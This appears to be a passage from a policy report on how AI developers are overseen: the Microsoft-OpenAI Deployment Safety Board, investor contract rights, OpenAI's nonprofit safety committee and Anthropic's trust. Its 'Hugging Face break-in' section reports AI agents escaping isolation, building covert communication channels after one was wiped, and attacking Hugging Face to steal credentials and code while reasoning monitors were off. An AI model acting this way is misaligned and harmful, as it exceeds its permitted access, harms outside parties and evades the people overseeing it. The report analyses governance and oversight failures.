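Some caution about the witnesses is reasonable. Musk brought the case, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* points out that he stood to gain from hindering OpenAI, which competes with his own AI company, xAI. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats soon after voting to dismiss Altman. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it.

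Murati is harder to dismiss as an enemy because, although she had complained about Altman's management before his dismissal in November 2023, she then supported his return. Campbell also gave OpenAI some credit. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" its approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. That comparison doesn't answer the charge that people ignored the DSB.

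TechCrunch notes that OpenAI publishes evaluations of its models and a safety framework, though the company declined to comment on its current approach to alignment, the problem of making very capable AI systems do what people intend. In May 2024, OpenAI had answered a more general criticism from Toner and McCauley, who argued publicly that AI companies could not govern themselves. Kachwala (2024) reported in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* that OpenAI's directors agreed that AI needed effective regulation. That same week, the company announced a safety and security committee led by its own directors.

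### Why the DSB was so easy to bypass

The three episodes have different culprits, and the directors or executives learned of each in a different way.

| Episode | Who took or proposed the risk | What Altman is said to have done | How the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in India, 2022 | Microsoft, perhaps with OpenAI's consent | Did not tell the directors | An employee told McCauley |
| GPT-4 enhancements, winter 2022 | OpenAI | Told the directors that the DSB had approved three | Toner learned that it had approved one |
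| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | OpenAI | Told Murati that the lawyers required no review | The head lawyer denied it |

The DSB does not raise the alarm itself in any of these accounts. It apparently depended on one of the companies to bring it a model, so a company could avoid a review by not asking for one. Even a DSB with a strong veto could not have stopped a test it didn't know about. To catch the Indian test in time, it would have needed its own way to see where the companies were running unreleased models, such as access to Microsoft's records of what it had installed in Bing.

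The directors were in a similar position. In a 2024 podcast that Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* quotes, Toner called Altman the directors' "main source of information about the company" and said that she and her colleagues had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If Altman also told them what the DSB had decided, then the DSB, which was meant to check his company, was reporting to the company's directors through him. Sending a copy of each decision directly to the directors would have exposed his claim about the three enhancements on the day he made it.

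The directors learned what they did from individuals who chose to tell them or to check. In Hagey's account, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, collected dozens of examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty, many with screenshots from Murati's messages. One example was the conversation about GPT-4 Turbo. Such evidence can be very good, but it arrives late, and only if somebody is angry or worried enough to gather it. An employee who expects to lose a job or a friend by speaking up has a strong reason to keep quiet.

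The other weakness was the lack of a penalty, without which even certain detection does not deter violations. None of the accounts of the Indian test mentions a penalty for Microsoft. OpenAI was badly placed to impose one because it was building its models on Microsoft's computers and could not easily break off relations over a test that had apparently done little harm.

Altman received the only severe sanction. TechCrunch reports that the directors dismissed him partly because of the Indian test and complaints about his management. They had no power to punish Microsoft, which had run the test. Altman was back within a week. According to Particle.news, Murati said she had backed his return because she thought OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Even people with a grievance will try to prevent a punishment that threatens to destroy the company. A fine, or a month's delay to the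 next release, would have been much easier to carry out.

Altman's alleged dishonesty explains only some of the DSB's problems. Two of the three episodes consist largely of things he is supposed to have said, and thezvi treats his conduct as the main issue. But it doesn't explain why Microsoft began the Indian test without approval. And even if the DSB would have worked well under a different chief executive, a board that restrains a developer only while the developer's chief executive is candid offers the least protection when people most need it.

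There is no known case in which the DSB held back a release that OpenAI wanted to make, but its successes would be hard to see. If its members quietly persuaded OpenAI to add a safeguard or wait a few weeks, nobody would have had a reason to leak it, whereas a breach interests journalists and is useful evidence in a lawsuit. Microsoft says that the DSB reviewed several models, and some of those reviews may well have led to changes. The companies could settle the matter by publishing even a short list of what the DSB delayed or altered.

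### Whether the DSB still exists

Neither company appears to have announced the end of the DSB. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026, which is a different document from OpenAI's framework of the same name, mentions neither the DSB nor OpenAI, and it gives no partner a vote at any stage. Microsoft's staff test a model for dangerous capabilities and recommend whether to deploy it, and the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. The company also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce.

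This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the framework mainly concerns models that Microsoft develops itself and wouldn't necessarily describe a board for reviewing OpenAI's. The framework's list of changes since its first version, in February 2025, includes new categories of risk and closer alignment with recent laws, but not the removal of a joint board. OpenAI's own release procedure also has no obvious place for Microsoft. The DSB may have lapsed, or it may still meet under an unpublished agreement.

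The framework also leaves out another company's model unless Microsoft retrains it with more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An OpenAI model that Microsoft put into Bing with only light changes, for a test like the Indian one, would not meet that condition and would presumably fall under Microsoft's general AI governance programme instead. If the DSB is gone, Microsoft's own managers would decide whether to try such a model on the public, within whatever limits the company's contract with OpenAI sets.

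## Do investors' contract rights make a developer more careful?

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was one of several ways Microsoft could influence OpenAI. Microsoft also had a claim on OpenAI's profits, supplied its computers and held rights to its technology. Large investors commonly bargain for rights like these. Outsiders know more about Microsoft's rights than about the DSB, because regulators and stock-market rules have forced the companies to disclose some of the terms.

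### What an investor can bargain for

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what the investors received. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The FTC withheld many names and details to protect trade secrets, so it is often unclear which company had which right.

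A consent right requires the developer to get the investor's approval before a particular step, such as a merger. Most of the rights the FTC staff describe are weaker. At least one cloud company's executives could advise the developer, and at least one cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. Neither right lets an investor stop an unsafe model, though the blacked-out passages may describe stronger rights.

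An observer seat lets an investor's representative attend board meetings without voting. Microsoft had one at OpenAI until July 2024, when it gave the seat up under scrutiny from competition regulators. Reid Hoffman was a full director of both companies for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's board in March 2023. He was on both boards when Microsoft ran its unapproved test in India. But a shared director can pass on only what he has been told, and there is no sign that Hoffman knew about the test.

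Investors also bargain over where and when the developer sells its models. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own before putting it on the partner's cloud. A safety board would want similar control over timing, but the cloud company wanted it to stop customers from getting the newest model elsewhere first.

Control of computing power is potentially the strongest right, because a developer can't start a large training run without computers. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019. But a supplier that refuses to provide computers also loses the sale. In an October 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The agreement gave Microsoft more to gain from OpenAI's training runs and less power to prevent them.

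The partnerships could help overseers become better informed. The FTC staff found that cloud companies received confidential information about models and development methods, and that the partners might place engineers in each other's offices. An engineer working beside the developer's staff could learn things that a report to a board would leave out. However, the cloud companies build competing models, and the FTC staff warn that they could use the information to do so. A developer therefore has a legitimate commercial reason to keep its partner away from its newest work, and competition regulators may agree.

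### The panel that was supposed to recognise AGI

OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft first invested, in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only pre-AGI technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the changes in this limit. By 2023, according to documents that The Information described, AGI meant systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is a poor measure of danger, since a model could help somebody make a biological weapon without earning anything.

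Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, because a declaration could end or change Microsoft's rights. OpenAI's sole power to decide is consistent with the profit test only if OpenAI also judged how much its systems could earn.

The October 2025 agreement was a compromise. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still declare AGI itself, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, wrote that the panel's verdict would lead to major changes in how the companies shared technology and revenue.

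| Microsoft's right | Effect of a verdict that OpenAI had reached AGI |
|---|---|
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Ends |
| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Ends (or in 2030, if there is no verdict by then) |
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to host the service through which other firms' software uses its models | Ends |
| A licence to OpenAI's models and products | None: it lasts through 2032 and includes models built after AGI |
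| A stake of about 27% in the company | None |

All of these consequences were commercial. The panel could not stop a training run or a release, and like the DSB, it could act only after a company came to it. A positive verdict would even have reduced outside scrutiny, because Microsoft would have lost its research rights just as OpenAI's systems became most powerful. Those rights covered models that OpenAI meant only for internal use.

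The clause gave Microsoft a financial reason to want AGI to arrive late, but not necessarily to want slow progress. Microsoft would have earned the most from models that sold extremely well and fell just short of the definition of AGI.

The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026, as Willison notes, the two companies said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison infers from the phrase about progress that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it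 was removed.

The panel probably never existed. OpenAI's October announcement did not name the experts or explain who would choose them, and neither company appears to have announced an appointment later. The companies may have chosen people privately, but OpenAI is not known to have formally declared AGI under the agreement, so any such experts probably never had a claim to judge.

The companies had ordinary business reasons for the change. The Decoder cites a report that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft thought this might break their contract. The new terms let OpenAI use any cloud. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's sales and secured payments that no panel could end early.

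The experts' independence could not protect the panel, because the companies were free to abolish it without anyone else's consent. The public lost little, since the panel had no power over safety. But two companies could abolish a joint safety board in the same way if it rested only on a contract between them. One might agree to do so in return for a cheaper supply deal, and the people the board protected would have no right to object. The founders could prevent this by requiring a third party's consent to abolish the board.

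### Safety promises and the investor's price

An investor can also gain power over a safety promise a developer has already made. OpenAI's charter contained a pledge, known as "merge and assist", to stop competing with a safer project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led safety work at OpenAI when Microsoft invested in 2019. According to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, his notes describe the pledge as his most important safety demand during that deal. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger.

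This account depends on the notes of a man who became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Altman disputes or does not recall several of the events described in the investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. There appears to be no report that Microsoft ever used the veto.

If Amodei's notes are right, Microsoft had an understandable reason to ask for it, since a merger could have handed the technology it was paying for to a competitor. But the pledge would have made a race less dangerous. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut safety to avoid losing, and a team that expects to join the winner has less to lose. An investor with a stake in only one team has little reason to let that team stand aside.

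A veto preserves the default, so it can prevent a developer from releasing a model, but also from dropping out of the race. A partner with a broad right to approve "major decisions" can therefore block precautions as well as risky actions. The partner may have unselfish reasons to block a precaution, because a merger between two leading developers would concentrate a great deal of power, and OpenAI might have misjudged which project was safer.

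When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind secured a promise, according to press reports, that Google would create an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. Google did not publish a list of the board's members or its decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether it restrained anyone. DeepMind's founders could have refused to sell without an ethics board, but after the sale they had to rely on either a contract they could enforce or Google's continued goodwill.

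### Anthropic's investors without votes

Anthropic has kept its largest partners from gaining much formal power. According to NDTV Profit, its strategic partners' non-voting shares usually become ordinary voting shares only when the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon's stake is also capped at 12%.

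Ordinary shareholders can't take control either. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company owned by the seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the LTBT chooses most of the directors. KSL reports that Anthropic has insulated itself from investor pressure so that it can pursue what it considers best for humanity. That insulation would also hinder an investor who wanted Anthropic to slow down.

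Investors can still influence Anthropic through the conditions they attach to their money. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google might have sensible financial reasons for doing so, but if a safety delay then caused Anthropic to miss a target, the company could lose some of that funding as well as the sales.

Anthropic probably has enough money to risk displeasing one investor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand, but also roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Those commitments give Anthropic a reason to keep releasing models even if none of its suppliers has a vote.

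### Would an investor choose to wait?

Investors in a leading developer could lose a lot of money if it has a serious accident. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, so an accident that cut OpenAI's value by a fifth would have cost Microsoft about $27 billion. Investors who expect to hold their shares for decades also have less reason to object to a three-month delay than a manager with a target to meet this year.

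But a shareholder takes part of the gains from a risky release as well as part of the losses. Suppose an investor owns 27% of the developer in the earlier invented example, where early release earns the developer $400 million and an incident costs it $5 billion. The investor's share is $108 million of the gain and $1.35 billion of the loss, so it prefers to wait only if waiting lowers the risk of an incident by more than eight percentage points. The developer has the same threshold, so shares alone give the investor no reason to be more careful than the developer.

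The investor's other business can change its choice. Suppose that an incident would also cost it $3 billion in lost customers and lawsuits over its own products, and then that it also earns $200 million by selling computing power for the early release:

| What the investor has at stake | Gain from early release | Loss from an incident | Risk that waiting must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | $108 million | $1.35 billion | More than 8 points |
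| Shares and its own products | $108 million | $4.35 billion | More than 2.5 points |
| Shares, its own products and computing sales | $308 million | $4.35 billion | More than 7.1 points |

In the example, waiting removes three points of risk, so only the investor with its own products at stake and no computing sales would use a veto. Reputation and liability restrain a partner most when it sells the model to its own customers and earns little from the developer's spending. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer AI models to their customers, but they also sell computing power to developers.

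Cloud companies also have some protection if the developer fails. FTC staff quote one that expected to reuse or resell the computers it had built for its partner if the partner ran out of money. Doing so wouldn't repair the company's reputation after a disaster, but the law usually limits a shareholder's loss to the value of its shares, so an investor doesn't normally have to compensate victims the developer can't pay.

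Investors may also underestimate the danger. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's filing for its public sale of shares mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, even a cautious investor could read the filing and see little reason to ask for a delay.

There is little evidence so far that investors restrain developers. Microsoft ran the Indian test itself, and Meta resisted the shareholders who raised children's safety. No investor is known to have used a contract right to delay a developer's model for safety reasons.

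An investor who wanted a safety veto would have to persuade the developer to grant one, perhaps by paying more for its shares. Anthropic has raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count, and a developer that attracts so much money can usually find another investor who doesn't ask for a veto.

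## Can trustees or a nonprofit parent stop a company's release?

On 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They had the legal right to do this, and Altman could not replace them the way a developer might replace a demanding investor, but he was back in the job five days later.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how quickly the directors lost control. By 18 November, sources were telling reporters that the board wanted Altman to return because investors and employees were pressing for it. On 20 November, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new AI laboratory. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that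 Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. When Altman returned, only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

The directors controlled the company, but they couldn't make its employees stay. If the staff had left, they would have gone on building AI models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority, and the directors would have been left running a company with almost no employees. This put pressure on the directors even without proof that the dismissal was illegal.

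This is weaker evidence about releases. The removal of a popular chief executive is far harder for staff to accept than a month's delay to a model, and the directors' only explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Employees also don't always favour speed. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Some of them might support a board that delayed a dangerous model.

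### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, and Delaware's attorney general issued a similar statement.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The settlement also requires the directors to disregard stockholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions and consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The memorandum makes the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and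 practices" of the company, in both the development and release of models. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.

The rule about the mission could make a large difference because it takes profit out of the decision. In the invented example of a $500 million release, the developer would wait only if waiting removed more than eight percentage points of risk. A director who ignored the company's earnings and considered only harm to the public would wait if doing so reduced the risk by any amount. However, the mission also lets directors count the good a model might do, such as helping to find a new medicine, so a director who believes in moving fast can still argue for a quick release.

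OpenAI would also find these terms harder to abandon than the AGI panel it had agreed with Microsoft. The Foundation must give a public official 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, a change of control or a reduction in its special rights as a shareholder. The notice gives the official time to object on behalf of people who have no seat on either board, but it isn't a veto.

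The committee's powers are harder to judge because they rest partly on an unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company, and because OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as matters of safety and security. Not For Private Gain asks, for instance, whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. It also asks OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a public sale of the company's shares, which may come in 2027 or sooner.

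### Two formal delays

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC. He isn't a director of the commercial company, but the memorandum gives him "full observation rights" at its board meetings. Shortly after the settlement, O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted or altered a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

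Kolter was more forthcoming in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

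This is the best public evidence so far that an overseer has held back a leading developer. Nobody has shown comparable evidence for the Deployment Safety Board or any investor. The requests for data are also encouraging, because the committee seems to have withheld approval until it saw evidence, as an uninformed superior can in Aghion and Tirole's model.

But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The company may have complied because it respects the committee, because the delays were short and cost little, or because it was already planning further tests. A delay that cost OpenAI a lot of money, and that its managers opposed, would be better evidence of the committee's power.

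### The Hugging Face break-in

The incident of July 2026 tested the committee in a different way, because the dangerous decisions concerned internal testing. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another and from the internet. Not For Private Gain pieces the events together from OpenAI's own disclosures, outside investigations and press reports:

- **12 May:** Agents begin communicating on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI notices that month but doesn't understand the significance.
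- **27 June:** OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI's repairs also wipe the message board, but the agents find another way to communicate within days.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations.
- **The following weekend:** About 700 of some 1,200 agents take part in an attack on Hugging Face. They steal internal credentials and copy private code.
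- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were behind the attack, so the committee could hardly have stopped it while it was happening. But the committee might have prevented it, because its task includes overseeing how the company develops models, and the choices that mattered were to let the evaluation continue in June and to resume testing on 7 July. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's managers told the committee about the earlier warnings. If they didn't, the committee, much like the Deployment Safety Board during the Indian test, had authority over a decision it didn't know about.

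OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. That is a sensible job for the committee and may lead to stricter rules, but the investigation comes after the harm.

Not For Private Gain argues that the break-in was probably foreseeable and avoidable, and questions whether OpenAI had considered only its mission. The first criticism is better founded than the second. Responders who misjudge a warning may simply be overconfident, and their mistake doesn't prove that anyone weighed profit against safety. But OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that models write out as they work, did not run on these evaluations, even though the company had previously stressed the importance of monitoring models it used internally. An overseer with its own staff might have asked why the monitors were off.

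The committee could still halt the release of OpenAI's Astra model, but it had no agreed standard for deciding whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* specified no safeguards for models with the most dangerous level of capability, because the company intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI then designated Astra as having critical cyber capabilities without having updated the framework. The company promised to revise it, and paused some of its training in August 2026.

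### A committee of part-time directors

When O'Brien interviewed Kolter, the committee had four members, and the other three also sat on the company's board. A director who supports a launch at one meeting may therefore have to question it at another. Not For Private Gain adds that the two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. All committee members work part-time. As of September 2026, the Foundation had no chief executive, and there was no public evidence that it had hired anyone to help them oversee the company.

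The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the company's success, with a stake of about 26% that was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The prospect of profit may not influence the directors' safety decisions, but their motives are difficult to check.

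The same wealth makes the Foundation's lack of staff hard to excuse. In March 2026, the Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year, so it could afford a few dozen analysts. The settlement also requires the company to provide the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs.

Asked during the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the commercial company does the research and "ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Research is easier to do where the models are, but the committee still needs people who can read that research and notice what is missing.

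The Foundation strengthened the committee in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the American government. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government job, so appointing him to the committee has deprived the government of some of his expertise.

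Reports of his exact position differ. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* said he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation, which is the better authority on its own directors, calls him a director of the Foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, and Stokel-Walker also describe him this way.

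The difference matters because the settlement required a second director, besides Kolter, to sit only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. By the Foundation's description, Christiano meets that requirement. But if the committee's three other members have all stayed, company directors still outnumber the others three to two.

The settlement also requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. OpenAI had not published the first by early September 2026, when it was nearly due. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to disclose when the committee has delayed models and what managers told it about the incidents that led up to the Hugging Face attack.

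Until the committee has its own staff, it will depend heavily on what the company's employees are willing to tell it, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Korbak and colleagues, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed their letter to the committee among others. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and unsure how far they could work with outside experts. The three acknowledge that other accounts are circulating, and they have an interest in having their own believed. Even if OpenAI had good reasons to dismiss them, frightened employees would tell the committee less. The outside evaluators described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* may supply some of the missing information.

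### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. It issued the trust a special class of shares, Class T, that let it elect a growing number of directors, and promised that these would be a majority within four years. According to Anthropic, directors elected by the trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

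Anthropic went public in November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

The trust's shares carry no right to profits and generally let it vote only to choose four of the board's seven directors, according to Anthropic's prospectus. The founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder votes, which lets them elect the other three. The Straits Times reports that a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast those votes, so any four founders can choose those three directors.

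The trustees may not be able to elect a majority of the board on their own. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a second-hand summary of news coverage, states that the trust elects only three directors by itself. The trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders will probably control that committee. The prospectus is compatible with this, since it describes the trust as "generally" having the authority to elect and remove its directors.

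Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls a majority of the board. If the summary is right, the trust's power over the board has made it easier for the founders to gain a say over the trust's fourth director.

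Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, the specialist in AI law, described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". CNA's list of current trustees includes Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Their reputations don't depend on Anthropic, which should help them disagree with it. But unlike Kolter and Christiano, they are not AI researchers by profession, so they would probably rely more on others to explain what a safety test had missed.

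### Do the trustees have a say over releases?

Anthropic describes the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". CNA reports that in practice the trust advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks. It has no known right to approve or stop a particular release.

The trustees would have to act through the board. If the four directors in the trust's class agreed, they could outvote the other three and tell Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to delay the release. But somebody would first have to bring them the decision, and Frazier has seen no explicit rule that management must do so. The directors would also have to balance the benefit to humanity against the stockholders' financial interests, whereas OpenAI's directors must set those interests aside when they decide about safety.

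The Los Angeles Times reports that on the day trading began, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety. Breaking this public promise would be embarrassing, but the promise doesn't give the trustees a right to decide how long is necessary.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Other experts in the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. That leeway makes it harder for a trustee to show that a director failed in their duty by approving a release.

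### Who can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains the original rules. The trustees could amend the trust jointly with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its majority, with the directors. Another route required a supermajority. The company could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. People whom a model might harm have no such right unless they are also large stockholders. At OpenAI, by contrast, the attorneys general can act for the public.

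Since the share sale, the founders have been able to end the trust if all seven agree and they win a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. Any one founder can therefore save the trust by refusing. This is a valuable protection if the founders disagree about a dangerous model, although The Straits Times notes that they have stayed united for five years. NPR doesn't specify whether the founders' own 50.1% counts towards the majority. If it does, they could dissolve the trust without persuading anyone else.

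| | OpenAI's SSC and Foundation | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Can it halt a release directly? | Yes, through the SSC | No known right |
| Power over the company's directors | The Foundation appoints all of them and can remove them | Elects four of seven, one perhaps only with the founders' consent |
| What directors must consider in safety decisions | Only the mission | The mission, people affected and stockholders |
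| Financial interest in the company | The Foundation owns about 26% | Trustees have none |
| Outside check on changing the structure | Attorneys general receive notice of some changes | Shareholders vote on ending the trust |
| Delays known to the public | Two formal requests, and others through requests for data | None |

If a dangerous release were days away, OpenAI's committee could order the company to stop, but Anthropic's trustees would have to work through the directors. The trustees have one advantage over the committee, since they lose nothing personally if a delay lowers the company's value.

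Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, according to NPR, or about $44 million each on average. A delay that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the average employee more than $4 million on paper. A serious accident could cost them more. The founders, who each own over $20 billion in shares, have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Even so, trustees who blocked a popular release would be asking the staff to risk a large financial loss.

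OpenAI's employees defeated their directors in 2023 by threatening to leave, but Anthropic's employees might be able to overcome their company's trustees without that threat. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, warned in the same NPR story that in a dispute over whether to delay a model by a few months for extra tests, the founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees' control.

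## Can competing developers police one another?

Trustees can restrain only their own company, while its rivals carry on. In Gan's study of three competing developers, a single company that slowed down achieved about 27% of the risk reduction that a rule for all three would bring. Competitors who shared a board could do better, because each could agree to slow down if the others did too. Competitors also share an interest in preventing an accident that would discredit them all.

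In November 2026 Dario Amodei gave a rough indication of how much that condition matters when he proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of 14 days. The two waits aren't exactly comparable, since the 14 days are a trial and Amodei may have proposed a longer wait than he expects Congress to accept. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, so a developer can take some steps alone.

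Companies with the power to slow one another down could misuse it. They could write rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, or set weak standards and advertise their models as certified. They could also agree to delay better products to keep selling the old ones.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slowdown. A pause that applies equally to everyone preserves the leader's advantage, so a leader may want one for selfish reasons as well as good ones.

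David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small specialised models can't. Exempting less capable models would address much of this objection, but safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anybody can download and alter.

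### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers already have a shared organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats against them and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

This exchange is useful because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may well work on another's. But the forum has no known power to delay a release, punish a member or inspect one without its consent. A member that learns of a danger from a rival can still release its own model the next day.

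### From Hassabis's essay to SAFA

The plan for a stronger body began with Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which on 14 July 2026 proposed an American standards body that the federal government would oversee and the industry would mostly pay for. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI.

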